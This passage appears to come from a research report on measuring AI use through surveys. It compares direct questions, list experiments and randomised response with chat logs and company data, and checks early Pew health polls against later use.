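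When people hide their present use but state their intentions honestly, a direct poll exaggerates the coming increase. The direct answers put current cheating at 9.6% and intended cheating at 22.5%, which suggests that the practice is about to more than double. The list estimates suggest no growth, with current cheating at 23.7% and intended cheating at 21.6%.

Contractor and Reyes found that an explicit ban on AI reduced the share of students who said they were likely to use it by 39 percentage points. Part of that drop presumably came from students who would obey the ban, but part may have come from students who only wanted to look obedient, and we can't tell from their answers how many did.

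A more recent list experiment found little sign of hiding. In July 2026, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues directly asked 504 people who take paid surveys on the website Prolific whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study, and 11.3% said yes (*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, 2026). A double list experiment with another 1,996 people implied 14.2%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The statement about AI use didn't mention breaking any rules, so people may have been less reluctant to admit to it.

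Agreement between the two methods doesn't prove that both are right. In a different sample of Prolific workers, all weekly ChatGPT users, donated chat histories showed that 68% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once. Some survey respondents may have forgotten using it, and a list experiment can't correct for that.

| Study | What people reported | Asked directly | Indirect estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
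| Ling and colleagues | Using AI as a student | 60% | 90% (peers) |
| Nguyen and Goto | Having cheated with ChatGPT | 9.6% | 23.7% (list) |
| Nguyen and Goto | Intending to cheat with ChatGPT | 22.5% | 21.6% (list) |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Having used AI on a paid study | 11.3% | 14.2% (double list) |

### Randomised response

Randomised response protects respondents' privacy by adding chance to their answers. In one version, each respondent rolls a die in private. Anyone who rolls a one must answer yes, anyone who rolls a six must answer no, and everyone else tells the truth. A yes then reveals little about the person who gave it, because they may have rolled a one.

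Researchers can still estimate the share of people who have done the sensitive thing. If 30% of all answers are yes, about 16.7 percentage points come from people who rolled a one. The other 13.3 points come from the two-thirds of respondents who answered truthfully, and dividing 13.3 by 66.7 gives an estimate of 20%. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error is about four points, compared with about 2.5 for a direct question and about 12 for the list experiment with 500 people in each group.

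The method depends on people following the instructions. Someone who has never used an AI companion may refuse to say yes when the die roll requires it. If 5% of respondents roll a one but answer no, the share of yes answers falls from 30% to 25%, and the estimate falls from 20% to 12.5%. If fewer than 16.7% of people say yes, the estimate is negative.

People also have to trust the procedure. Bursztyn and colleagues cite experiments in which more than 79% of respondents said they completely understood the instructions, but fewer than 23% trusted that the method protected their anonymity. Elaborate protections can also suggest to respondents that the question is dangerous.

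### Do the indirect methods get closer to the truth?

On average, randomised response raises the reported share of people who engage in stigmatised behaviour, by 11 points in one analysis that Bursztyn and colleagues cite. Researchers often treat a higher figure as more accurate, but it could come from users who have stopped hiding or from non-users who misunderstood the method. To tell the difference, researchers need to know what each respondent actually did.

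Bursztyn and colleagues found only two studies that checked list experiments against records of actual behaviour, one on tax evasion by firms in Uganda and one on voting. In both, the list experiment was less accurate than a direct question. In Uganda, its false-positive rate was about 18%, compared with 5% for direct questions, apparently because the task confused people. In the voting study, some respondents seem to have given a plausible number without counting. Checks on randomised response gave very uneven results.

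Careless answers can make it look as if people are hiding their behaviour. Suppose the control list in a list experiment has four statements, the other list adds a fifth, sensitive one, and 10% of respondents pick any possible number at random. Those respondents will average 2 on the shorter list and 2.5 on the longer one. If 10% of the careful respondents have done the sensitive thing, the experiment will give an estimate of 14%, four points too high, even though nobody tried to hide or exaggerate anything.

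Bursztyn and colleagues cite a study in which asking people how their social circles intended to vote predicted election results better than asking about their own votes. Each respondent in effect reports on several people, which can help even when there is no stigma. The approach works best when people know the group well, so asking about "your five closest friends" should produce better answers than asking about "your peers". It works badly when people hide the behaviour from their friends.

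### How large is the bias usually?

Blair and colleagues compared direct questions with nearly all the list experiments they could find, published and unpublished, up to the end of 2017. They concluded that the bias in direct answers was typically smaller than 10 percentage points and close to zero on some subjects. When people were expected to hide a behaviour or opinion, direct questions understated how common it was by an average of 3.5 percentage points, according to *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, which corrects several of their article's figures.

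The average bias varied by subject. People understated vote buying by 8.4 points. In authoritarian countries, where an honest answer could be dangerous, they overstated support for the regime by 14.2 points. For attitudes towards gay and lesbian people, the bias was indistinguishable from zero.

These results suggest that ordinary polls should usually use direct questions. With 1,000 respondents, a list experiment estimates a behaviour more accurately than a direct question only if the direct question's bias exceeds 5.6 points. With 2,000 respondents, the threshold is 3.9 points. The average bias is 3.5 points, so at either sample size a list experiment would remove the bias on average but add a larger random error.

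Denial can be widespread even when the average bias is small in percentage points. The bias equals the share of people who do something multiplied by the share of them who deny it. If 10% of people use an AI companion and 35% of those users deny it, the bias is 3.5 points, but the poll misses more than a third of users. If 90% of students used AI and a third of them denied it, the bias would be 30 points, as in the Chicago study's preferred explanation. The review therefore doesn't rule out that explanation, although a gap that large would be unusual.

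Denial can be very common when people have something to lose. Bursztyn and colleagues found that, in some studies, self-reports of business tax evasion, social security fraud and cheating were less than half the true figure. In the Ugandan study, 85% of the firms that evaded tax denied it when asked directly. Honest firms rarely claimed to have evaded tax, as one would expect if shame or fear, rather than carelessness, caused most of the errors.

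### Interviewers, screens and wording

People tend to be more candid when no interviewer is listening. Bursztyn and colleagues describe an experiment during Norway's 2019 local elections, in which researchers randomly assigned people to a phone or web survey and checked their answers against official records. On the phone, 4.2% falsely claimed to have voted, compared with 2.8% online. Hardly anyone in either group (0.3%) falsely denied having voted.

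A difference of 1.4 points is small, but it concerns voting, which people like to claim rather than hide. The effect could be larger for AI companionship, since telling an interviewer that you have a chatbot partner is more awkward than ticking a box. Comparisons between polls should therefore account for how respondents answered. If one year's poll used interviewers and the next year's used a website, some of the apparent growth may come from respondents being more candid.

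People can still have reasons to hide their AI use when they complete a survey alone. The students in Vietnam also answered online, and the Chicago survey was anonymous. A family member may be able to see the screen, and respondents may doubt that the pollster will keep their answers private. Web surveys that recruit volunteers also have the opposite problem, the bogus yes answers that Mercer found.

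Pollsters can also try gentler wording. *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025), a pilot study of an online master's course at Georgia Tech, asked students how often they had cheated with AI instead of whether they had. It also asked whether they knew someone who had, partly to make the personal question less uncomfortable. Evidence on forgiving wording is mixed. If a question opens with a long preamble about how common and understandable a behaviour is, that may make people realise the question is sensitive, or encourage them to claim something they haven't done.

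### Health, therapy and romance

Evidence from list experiments and randomised response is much scarcer for AI used for health, therapy or romance than for coursework, and the student results may not carry over. Students who admit to using AI risk a penalty. Someone who asks a chatbot about depression breaks no rule, but may fear what an employer or relative would think, or dislike what admitting it would imply about them. These methods can help when people fear others' judgement, but do little when people are unwilling to admit something to themselves.

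Peer questions would probably also work differently for companion apps than for ChatGPT. Students can see ChatGPT on a classmate's laptop, which may lead them to overestimate its use. Most companion app users talk to the app in private, so their friends may not know. People asked how many of their friends use one could therefore guess too low, or they could guess too high because they have read many news stories about chatbot romances.

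A forecaster who lacks an indirect estimate can still test how much hiding would matter. Let d be the share of users who deny using AI and f the share of non-users who falsely claim to use it. Then:

true use = (reported use − f) / (1 − d − f)

In a Pew survey, about 10% of American adults said they used chatbots for emotional support. Assuming no non-users claimed to, true use would be about 14% if 30% of users denied it and 33% if 70% did. Blair and colleagues cite an analysis in which between 30% and 70% of people with clinically confirmed drug use underreported it, so such denial rates are possible for a heavily stigmatised behaviour, though probably too high for most uses of a chatbot.

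False claims of use can offset much of this underreporting. If 30% of users deny their use and 3% of non-users falsely claim it, true use is 10.4%, almost the same as the poll's figure. Estimating the denial rate d and the false-claim rate f requires evidence of use that doesn't depend on what respondents say.

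## How closely does reported AI use match recorded use?

Forecasters usually score a forecast against a later survey, which may also be wrong. Comparing that survey's answers with records of what people did with AI can show how inaccurate it is.

Suppose one survey asks adults whether they plan to use a chatbot for emotional support, and a later survey asks whether they use one. If 20% plan to and all of them do, but a quarter of them hide it in both surveys, 15% will report planning to use one and 15% will report using one. The forecast will look perfect, although it missed a quarter of the users. If they hide only their use, the surveys will show 20% and then 15%, and a correct forecast will look five points too high. A forecaster who calibrates on that result will conclude that only 75% of planners follow through, and will wrongly cut the next forecast by a quarter.

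Surveys disagree even on how many people use AI. The technology analyst Evans (2025) pointed out that Gallup put daily use at 8%, and that its 2024 figure was half what other surveys found. When two surveys differ that much, a forecast that falls between them will look too high or too low depending on which survey it is compared with.

### Browsing histories and chat logs

Emily McKinley and three colleagues collected up to 90 days of browsing history from 499 university students and 455 members of the public. They also asked the members of the public how often they used AI, and the answers correlated only moderately with the browsing data. On average, AI sites made up 1% of the students' website visits and 0.44% of the public's, according to *Most people rarely use AI* (Dolan, 2025).

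The percentages make AI use look rarer than it was. People in the two samples made more than 14 million website visits, or about 15,000 each. One per cent of 15,000 is 150 visits to AI sites in three months, which is more than one a day. Most students were probably well below this average, because a few heavy users accounted for most of the AI visits. Visit counts also don't measure time spent, since a visit can last a minute or an hour.

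The correlation could be moderate even if people answered accurately, because the question covered all their AI use, while the histories covered only the Chrome browser and left out phone apps. Someone who used ChatGPT every day on a phone could truthfully say so and still have no AI visits on record. The correlation also doesn't show whether people overstated or understated their use. The histories record that someone opened ChatGPT but not what they typed, so we can't use them to count how many people asked about their health or their marriage.

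*Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use* (Voncken, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared survey answers with chat logs that users had exported from ChatGPT and donated. The surveys gave a workable idea of how much people used ChatGPT, but the logs showed more about how they used it and what for. Surveys easily miss one-line exchanges. That could matter for health and personal advice, because a question about a rash may be only one line long.

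Voncken compared the two sources as groups, without linking each person's answers to their own log, so individual errors may have cancelled out.

### What people do with companion chatbots

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, linked survey answers to chat histories from the same people. They surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, an app where people chat with user-created characters. For an extra $20, some of these users also donated their chat histories, which contained 4,664 conversations in total. The paper and its published supplement put the number of donors at 237, but Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026) gives 244.

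| Measure of companionship use | Based on | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Named companionship as their main purpose | 1,131 users | 11.8% |
| Described their chatbots in companionship terms | 1,131 users | 51.0% |
| Had at least one companionship conversation | 237 donors | 92.9% |

The wording of the questions, which is given in full in the supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, explains the difference between the first two figures better than forgetting or concealment does. Both figures come from the same people in the same survey, so forgetting is an unlikely cause, and someone trying to hide a chatbot relationship would be unlikely to call the chatbot a partner. The question about purpose allowed only one answer, so people who came mainly for entertainment could not also choose companionship. The other question asked users to describe the relationship in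 a few keywords and offered "friend, system, partner, tool" as examples. Two of these count as companionship terms, so the question may have prompted some of the answers.

Users sought emotional or social support in 80.3% of the donated conversations, and 68.0% contained romantic or intimate role-play. The 92.9% alone would be weak evidence that companionship was this common, because a donor needed only one such conversation to be counted. Donors shared about 20 conversations each on average. If each conversation had only a 12% chance of involving companionship, about 92% of people with 20 conversations would still have at least one.

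It is less clear how many of these users were seeking support for themselves. In one of the supplement's examples of emotional and social support, a user asks a wise being for the strength to carry on a legacy during an ongoing conflict. This sounds more like a character in a story than someone seeking support. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) shows how much can depend on whether such conversations are counted. The study started with 553 transcripts donated by users of companion chatbots, then excluded role-play unconnected to the user's real identity and transcripts that were too short. This left only 98 of the 496 Character.AI transcripts, compared with 47 of the 57 from Replika, an app built around a personal AI companion.

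The 92.9% is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' report that 47.8% of donors who had not named companionship as their main purpose had at least one companion-like conversation. Even if all the donors who had named companionship had one, the total could reach 92.9% only if they made up about 86% of donors. Only 11.8% of all users named companionship, and the supplement shows that they were no more likely than others to donate. If they made up 11.8% of donors, the total would be at most about 54%. The May 2026 version still gives both figures.

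The 47.8% may be a share of conversations rather than people, though the paper doesn't describe it that way. Whether the true figure is 54% or 93%, far more donors had such conversations than their answers about their main purpose suggest. Asking people what they mainly use AI for is therefore a poor way to find out how many ever use it for company.

Donors may also differ from other users. Single people, long-standing users and those more willing to disclose personal matters were more likely to donate, while people with higher well-being were less likely to. According to the supplement's text, heavier users were also more likely to donate, but its table shows the opposite. Donors chose which conversations to share and could redact them first.

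Sehgal and colleagues found that established users who made a follow-up donation used ChatGPT about as much as those who didn't, with a median of about one conversation every four days in both groups. But the researchers could already see both groups' ChatGPT histories, so the comparison provides little evidence about people who would never let researchers see theirs.

### Asking AI to decide

People also misjudge what kind of personal advice they seek. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) sorted personal requests into eight roles a user can give AI. In four, called oracle roles, the user wants AI to interpret a situation, judge it, make a decision or write a personal message. Each oracle role has a counterpart in which the user wants only help with thinking or editing. For example, a user who asks "What should my fitness goals be?" wants AI to decide, while one who asks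 "What are some approaches for identifying fitness goals?" wants options.

Fifty-two Americans who regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters ranked eight roles by how often they had used them. They then uploaded their chat histories to a tool that used an AI model to classify 140,834 messages. Only 12 of the 52 had correctly named their most frequent role, compared with the six or seven expected from random guessing.

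Participants mostly erred by ranking oracle roles too low. When an oracle role was among a person's three most frequent, they ranked it in their bottom three or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for the other roles. Asking AI to decide was the most common role, but participants as a group ranked it third. They ranked asking it to lay out different considerations second, though it was second to last.

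Some of this mismatch may come from the classifier. On a test sample, its labels matched those of two human annotators 72% and 74% of the time, so its errors would have caused some mismatches in people's most frequent role even if they had remembered their use perfectly. Random errors don't easily explain why people underrated the oracle roles so much more than the others. But participants may have understood the roles differently from the way the classifier applied them, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge.

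Most participants don't seem to have been hiding their AI use. When they saw an analysis of their own messages, 35 of the 52 expressed surprise and 51 accepted it as accurate. One had not realised that they asked AI what to think or do 66% of the time. People may accept a detailed personal report too readily, but someone who had knowingly concealed this use would probably not have been surprised. The participants had also agreed in advance to let the tool analyse their histories.

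The sample was small and highly selected. Of 932 people who started the screening survey, 139 qualified and 52 finished the study. The result therefore shows that heavy personal users can badly misjudge their own habits, but not how common these errors are among all users.

After seeing the analysis, 19 of the 52 participants said they intended to ask AI for judgements and decisions less often, but the researchers did not check whether anyone did. Doing so would mean reversing a strong trend, because the average participant's messages had doubled every year and their requests for judgements and decisions had grown slightly faster. Someone who halves the share of their messages that make such requests, but sends twice as many messages overall, will make as many requests as before.

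### What company data leave out

AI companies can see what all their users do, not just volunteers. OpenAI publishes statistics, called OpenAI Signals, based on a million messages a month from adults with consumer ChatGPT accounts. An AI model classifies each message by topic. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that practical guidance rose from 26.1% of messages in July 2024 to 28.1% in September 2026, and is now the largest category. This category includes tutoring, how-to advice and ideas as well as health and fitness questions, so the 28.1% is a poor guide to how many people use ChatGPT for health.

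Even a separate figure for health would give a share of messages, while polls give a share of people. If 5% of ChatGPT messages are about health, every user might ask about health in one message out of 20, or 5% of users might ask about nothing else while the rest never ask about it. The share of users who have adopted ChatGPT for health could therefore be 100% or 5%.

OpenAI also leaves out people who have deleted their accounts or opted out of having their data used for training. Someone who tells ChatGPT about their depression has more reason than most to opt out. If 10% of users sought emotional support, and 30% of them opted out compared with 10% of everyone else, their share of the remaining users would be 8%.

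Other companies define a user differently. *Not everyone is using AI for everything* (2026) reports Microsoft's estimate that just over 30% of working-age Americans use AI, but Microsoft counts only people with at least 90 minutes of use. Pew's surveys find that about half of adults use chatbots, but they have no such threshold, so both figures can be right.

Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, an independent source, analyses 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026, which 65,689 American adults volunteered to share. Health was the main subject of 10.2% of the conversations, more than any of the other 27 subjects. When a classifier checked every conversation for health content, including emotional support, the share rose to 22%. 49% of the people had at least one conversation in which health was the main or a secondary subject. A forecaster could therefore score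 the same prediction against 10%, 22% or 49%, although only the 49% is a share of people, as an adoption forecast would be.

Emotional support made up 20% of the panel's health conversations, or about 4% of all conversations. These are shares of conversations, not of people, so they can't directly confirm or contradict a poll finding that one adult in ten uses chatbots for support.

Pew's surveys imply that about two-thirds of American chatbot users use them for health, compared with 49% in the Rutgers panel. Pew asked about all chatbots, while the panel shared only ChatGPT conversations from a single year, so the gap doesn't prove that people exaggerate. But if many people were hiding ordinary health questions, the survey figure would probably be the lower one.

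Some researchers distrust company reports because the companies decide what to release. In Guo's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, Stanford computer scientist Anka Reuel complains that no independent source exists to corroborate them. She co-leads the AI Observatory, which combines seven existing datasets containing 24,521 conversations from 2023 to 2025 between 5,000 users and 52 AI models. Researchers can use these conversations to find something a company report has missed. However, the collection is small compared with OpenAI's million messages a month, and it is too small and too old to give a reliable current figure for a rare use.

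Sexual and romantic conversations are especially likely to be missing from usage records. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that recent reports by OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention erotic content, possibly because the companies put it in a broader category. Public datasets can have the same gap. Cheng and colleagues analysed a version of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, that excluded 1.5 million conversations flagged as toxic and kept 3.2 million. If the flagged conversations include much of the sexual role-play, a count based on the rest will underestimate companionship use.

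Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* acknowledges that AI companies often analyse their data to answer their own questions, and that public datasets lean towards casual use. In a pilot programme, Anthropic let outside researchers choose what to study in Claude conversations. The researchers saw descriptions of groups of conversations and the number in each group, but not the conversations. Anthropic kept the right to review the work for reasons such as user privacy. The programme gives outsiders more say over which uses to count, but counts alone can't show how many users would deny those uses in a survey.

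Comparing reported AI use with recorded use requires survey answers and usage records from the same people. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI collected some users' answers to a short pop-up survey and linked them to records from their accounts. The survey mainly asked whether people saw ChatGPT as a tool or a companion. The same method could test whether people accurately report seeking health advice or emotional support.

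### Forgetting, definitions and concealment

People's reports can differ from their records because they forget, define the use differently from the researcher, or hide it. Each problem has a different remedy, so pollsters need to know which is happening. Asking about the past week instead of the past year reduces forgetting. Describing a specific act, such as telling a chatbot that you feel lonely, reduces disagreement about what counts as emotional support. Neither change helps much when people are hiding their use.

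Misremembering dates can also make reported use too high. Someone who asked a chatbot about a symptom 14 months ago may remember doing so within the past year. Concealment mostly lowers reported use when the use is stigmatised, so if records show that many people overstated their use, memory errors or differing definitions are more likely explanations.

A study could separate the three causes by questioning people in stages. Suppose a classifier finds requests for emotional support in 300 users' chatbot logs from the past month, but only 120 of those users say they sought it. The researchers then define emotional support, and another 80, who had defined it differently, say yes. Next, the researchers show the remaining 100 the dates and topics of their conversations, and 60, who had probably forgotten, recognise them as requests for support. The last 40 may be hiding their use, or the classifier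 may have mistaken role-play or a question about a friend for a request for support.

In this example, 60% of users did not report their use at first, but at most 13% were concealing it. A forecaster correcting the original poll needs the 60% figure, because an omission lowers the reported total whatever its cause. The 13% figure matters more to a pollster deciding whether to pay for a list experiment, which can help only with concealment.

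Even this design would probably underestimate how often people conceal their AI use, because those who are ashamed of their conversations can delete them before donating their logs or refuse to take part.

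## How did early polls on AI for health turn out?

Pew Research Center surveyed 11,004 American adults about AI in health and medicine on 12–18 December 2022, less than three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Pollsters have since asked people whether they use chatbots for health, which allows a comparison between the early answers and later use. The comparison is rough because the later polls covered different people and rely on self-reported use.

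### What Pew asked in 2022

Readers could easily mistake two of the results for forecasts. In one, 79% of adults said they would not want to use a chatbot if they were seeking mental-health support. In the other, 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their doctor relied on AI.

*American Trends Panel Wave 119* (2023) gives the exact wording of Pew Research Center's mental-health question, which went to a random half of the sample, 5,511 people. Pew first told them about chatbots "designed to support a person's mental health", which reply to people's feelings or concerns with no human involved. The question began "Would you personally want to use an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot" and ended "if you were seeking mental health support?" Four percent said they definitely would, 16% probably would, 41% probably would not and 38% definitely would not.

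All 11,004 respondents answered the other question, "How would you feel if your health care provider relied on AI to do ..." Seven percent said they would be very comfortable, 32% somewhat comfortable, 37% somewhat uncomfortable and 23% very uncomfortable.

The first question was about what people would want in a situation many of them were not in, and the second was about how they would feel about someone else's decision. Neither was about a plan or included a date.

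### How use grew

KFF, an American health-policy research organisation, has twice asked adults how often they use AI tools or chatbots to find health information and advice. Monthly use rose from 17% to 29% in two years (KFF, 2026). How fast use grew depends on how often someone must use these tools to count as a user.

| Used AI for health information | June 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | 6% | 7% |
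| At least weekly | 13% | 20% |
| At least monthly | 17% | 29% |
| At least occasionally | 36% | 59% |

A 2024 forecast of almost no growth would have been right for daily use but far too low for every other measure of use. About half of the 23-point rise in overall use came from people who chose "occasionally", the lowest level above "never".

Other polls also found substantial use. In a Gallup survey of 5,660 adults in late 2025, one in four had used AI for health information or advice, according to West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI Before, After, and Sometimes Instead of* (2026). An Associated Press story carried by PBS (2026) specifies that this was in the past 30 days. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that in June 2026, 34% of adults used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons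 in Pew Research Center's questionnaire. None of those reasons concerned mental health, so the 34% can't be used to check the 2022 mental-health answer.

KFF (2026) polled adults in February and March 2026 and found that 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year, including 29% for physical health and 16% for mental health. Among adults under 30, 28% had used it for mental health, compared with 8% of those aged 50 and over.

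### Did the 20% predict the 16%?

In 2022, 20% of adults said they would want a chatbot's help, and just over three years later 16% had used AI for their mental health. The two figures measure different things and are close only because several differences happen to offset one another, so the four-point gap does not show that the poll accurately forecast the use of a product few people had tried.

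The biggest difference is that Pew's 20% is conditional on people seeking mental-health support, while KFF's 16% is a share of all adults. A forecaster therefore first has to multiply the 20% by the share who seek support. The table does this for four possible shares. It also calculates, from later use, what proportion of those seeking support must have used AI, assuming that everyone who used AI for mental health was seeking support. The last column uses a lower estimate of use, 10%, from a Pew survey described below.

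| Adults seeking support | Forecast from Pew's 20% | Rate among seekers if 16% of adults used AI | Rate among seekers if 10% did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 80% | 50% |
| 25% | 5% | 64% | 40% |
| 50% | 10% | 32% | 20% |
| 80% | 16% | 20% | 12.5% |

Pew's 20% gives a forecast of 16% only if 80% of adults seek mental-health support. KFF did find that 80% had sought information or advice from a health professional in the past year, but that figure includes physical health, so the share for mental health alone is presumably much lower. If it was 25%, Pew's result implied that 5% of adults would use a chatbot, less than a third of the share KFF found. In that case, Pew's poll greatly underestimated use.

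KFF's figure is also broader than Pew's question, because it includes people who only looked something up. Among all adults, 11% had used AI to look up symptoms or general information about a mental-health condition, 11% to get advice or coping skills, 10% to understand and compare treatments, and 9% to talk through personal concerns, as they might with a companion. That last use is closest to what Pew described in 2022.

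Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) gives a similar figure from February 2026, when 10% of adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice. The Gallup survey implies a lower figure of about 6%, since about a quarter of adults had used AI for health in the past 30 days and 24% of those had used it to explore mental-health or emotional concerns.

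Taken as a forecast for all adults, the 20% was too high, at about twice the 9% or 10%. If the forecaster applies it only to adults who sought support, the forecast was nearly right if they made up about half of all adults, and too low if they made up less.

In 2022, 68% of respondents had also heard nothing at all about mental-health chatbots, and 47% were not sure whether they were an advance. Tyson, Pasquini and colleagues report in *60% of Americans Would Be Uncomfortable With Provider Relying on AI* (2023) that 71% of people who had heard of the chatbots would not want to use one, compared with 79% of all adults. If everyone had heard of them and felt the same way as those who had, about 28% would have wanted one instead of 20%. That may overstate the effect of awareness, because people who had already heard of them were probably more interested to begin with.

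Pew also described a specialised product, whereas KFF asked about AI tools and chatbots in general. A person could say no to a therapy chatbot in 2022 and ask ChatGPT about panic attacks in 2026 without having changed their mind. Pew's description emphasised that no human was involved, which may have led people to picture a replacement for a therapist. But many later used AI alongside professional care. In KFF's poll, 42% of those who used AI for mental health said they followed up with a mental-health professional.

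People can also use a chatbot when they would rather not, as happened with video appointments. KFF found that 30% of uninsured adults had used AI for mental-health advice, compared with 14% of insured adults. Age explains part of that difference, since younger adults are more likely to be uninsured, but cost and access matter too. Among under-30s who had used AI for physical or mental health, 38% said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. Pew did not specify in its question what a therapist would cost or how long the wait would be.

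The missing date is another problem, because an undated forecast of a rising figure eventually comes true unless the figure stops short of it. KFF's monthly figure for health rose by 12 points in two years, and if mental-health use has been rising too, it could pass 20% at some point.

Having many later figures to choose from also makes it easy to find one that matches. In February 2026, 20% of adults used chatbots for medical advice, the same share who had wanted one for mental-health support. In June 2024, KFF found that 29% of adults trusted chatbots to provide reliable health information, and two years later 29% used AI for health at least monthly. Neither earlier figure was a forecast of the later one. Manski's bounds are too wide to show whether such a match is meaningful, since a 20% intention share is consistent with anything from 10% to 60%.

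Even if the totals had matched for good reasons, they wouldn't show who the users were. If half of the people who wanted a chatbot in 2022 had used AI for mental health by 2026, 7.5% of everyone else must have used it too for the overall figure to reach 16%. If only 30% of the willing group had used it, the figure for everyone else would be 12.5%, and everyone else would account for 10 of the 16 points. Some of the panel members who answered in December 2022 probably still take part, so Pew could find out which case is closer to the truth by linking their old answers to their current use. This would also show what share of the people who answered "probably not" went on to use AI for mental health.

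### Discomfort with a doctor's AI

The 60% who were uncomfortable with a doctor relying on AI may still have been willing to consult AI about their own health. People who ask a chatbot choose the question and can ignore the answer, whereas a patient whose doctor relies on AI has not chosen the tool and may not know how much it influenced the diagnosis.

The concerns Tyson and colleagues recorded were mostly about medical care as an institution. Fifty-seven percent of respondents thought AI would harm the relationship between patients and providers, and 75% worried more that providers would adopt AI too fast than too slowly. Someone could hold both views and still ask a chatbot about a rash.

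Discomfort was a poor guide even to people's views on specific medical uses of AI. In the same survey, 65% said they would want AI in their own skin-cancer screening, 40% would want an AI surgical robot and 31% would want AI to help decide their pain medication after surgery. Skin-cancer screening is a form of diagnosis, which the comfort question mentioned. Since 60% were uncomfortable in general, at least a quarter of respondents must have been uncomfortable but still wanted AI for their screening.

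The comfort question also poorly predicted which groups would use chatbots. In 2022, 44% of adults under 30 and 35% of those aged 65 and over were comfortable with a doctor relying on AI. By February 2026, 27% of the younger group and 11% of the older group used chatbots for medical advice, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Younger adults were about a quarter more likely to be comfortable, but about two and a half times as likely to use a chatbot.

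Polling instead overstated the difference between men and women. Men were much more comfortable than women (46% versus 33%), which would suggest a large gap in use. But Fierce Healthcare's *AI chatbot use for health information up 16% from 2024*, an article about a survey by the investment and advisory firm Rock Health, reports only slightly higher use among men. Kikuchi and colleagues named Asian Americans, adults under 50, college graduates and people with high incomes as the groups most likely to use chatbots for health, but did not name men.

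### Why polls of health use disagree

Judging an early poll requires a reliable figure for how many people went on to use AI for health, and recent polls disagree widely on that figure. Some of the disagreement might come from what pollsters call the technology. In June 2025 Verasight tested this by randomly splitting respondents into two groups and asking how often they had used AI to get health information in the past year.

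Verasight's *Nearly half of Americans didn't use any AI health tools* reports that 52% of one group of 490 people had used "an artificial intelligence tool". The other group, of 510, was asked about "a large language model", the technical name for the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Verasight's *Half of Americans didn't turn to large language models for health questions* reports that 49% of that group had used one. The difference of about three points is well within its margin of error of nearly eight points. Both questions named ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as examples, so people who didn't know the technical term could still tell what Verasight meant.

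The answer options seem to matter more. Eight months later, KFF also asked about the past year and found only 32%. Verasight's scale included "once or twice", which 21% of the first group and 20% of the second chose. Without those people, Verasight's figures would be 32% and 29%, close to KFF's. People who have asked a chatbot about their health once or twice may say so when a pollster offers that answer, but otherwise forget it or decide it doesn't count. The two pollsters also recruit respondents differently, which could account for some of the gap.

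Two KFF polls differ from each other by more than KFF's results differ from Verasight's. In early 2026, 32% of adults said they had used AI for health in the past year, but in May 59% said they used it at least occasionally. Both could be accurate only if about 27% of adults either started using it that spring or use it "occasionally" but less than once a year. More likely, the May figure is higher because "occasionally" is an easy answer to choose.

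Offering respondents more options can also raise the share who choose at least one. Pew found in February 2026 that 20% of adults used chatbots for medical advice. Four months later it asked about eight separate reasons, and 34% chose at least one. The most common, chosen by 28%, was getting health information quickly, which many people may not regard as medical advice.

| Poll | Date | What counted as use | Share of adults |
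|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | June 2025 | Any use in the past year | 49–52% |
| West Health | Oct–Dec 2025 | Use in the past 30 days | 25% |
| Pew Research Center | Feb 2026 | Ever use for medical advice | 20% |
| KFF | Feb–Mar 2026 | Any use in the past year | 32% |
| KFF | May 2026 | At least monthly | 29% |
| KFF | May 2026 | At least occasionally | 59% |
| Kikuchi and colleagues | June 2026 | Ever use for one of eight reasons | 34% |

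Pew's figure for "ever use" (20%) is lower than Gallup's for the past 30 days (25%), though it would be higher if the polls measured the same behaviour in the same way. Polls with similar time windows can agree well. Gallup's 25% is close to the 29% KFF found for monthly use about six months later, and growth could explain the difference.

Mental-health figures vary even more. Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* reports that 53.6% of 507 adults surveyed by George Mason University in December 2025 said they used chatbots to help manage stress, anxiety or other mental-health needs, and about 15% said they did so every day. Two months later, Pew found that only 10% ever used chatbots for emotional support, and in June it found that 51% used them for any purpose.

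The word "stress" may explain part of the gap, because a chatbot can reduce stress by planning a busy week or drafting a difficult email, without discussing anyone's feelings. But the figure exceeds Pew's estimate of all chatbot users, so it probably also reflects who took part or how carefully they answered. Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare*, from May 2026, suggests much lower use, with more than eight in ten adults never having disclosed mental-health concerns to an AI tool.

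A forecaster who checked the 2022 answer against George Mason's figure would conclude that people had greatly understated their interest, while one who used Gallup's 6% would conclude the opposite. Usage records can't easily show which conclusion is right, since companies mostly publish shares of messages rather than of people. The fairest approach is to choose the measure before looking at the results. The 10% in Pew's February survey is a reasonable choice because it comes from the same pollster and concerns support rather than information.

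### People who said they might use AI

A better test would start with a question about future use. *AI Is Changing How Americans Access Health Information* (Burke-Garcia, 2025) reports an October 2025 NORC survey of 1,096 adults that included one. Twenty-seven percent had used AI to get health information at least once, and another 24% had not but might in future. Unlike the AP-NORC election poll, this survey separated people who had already used AI from those who might start.

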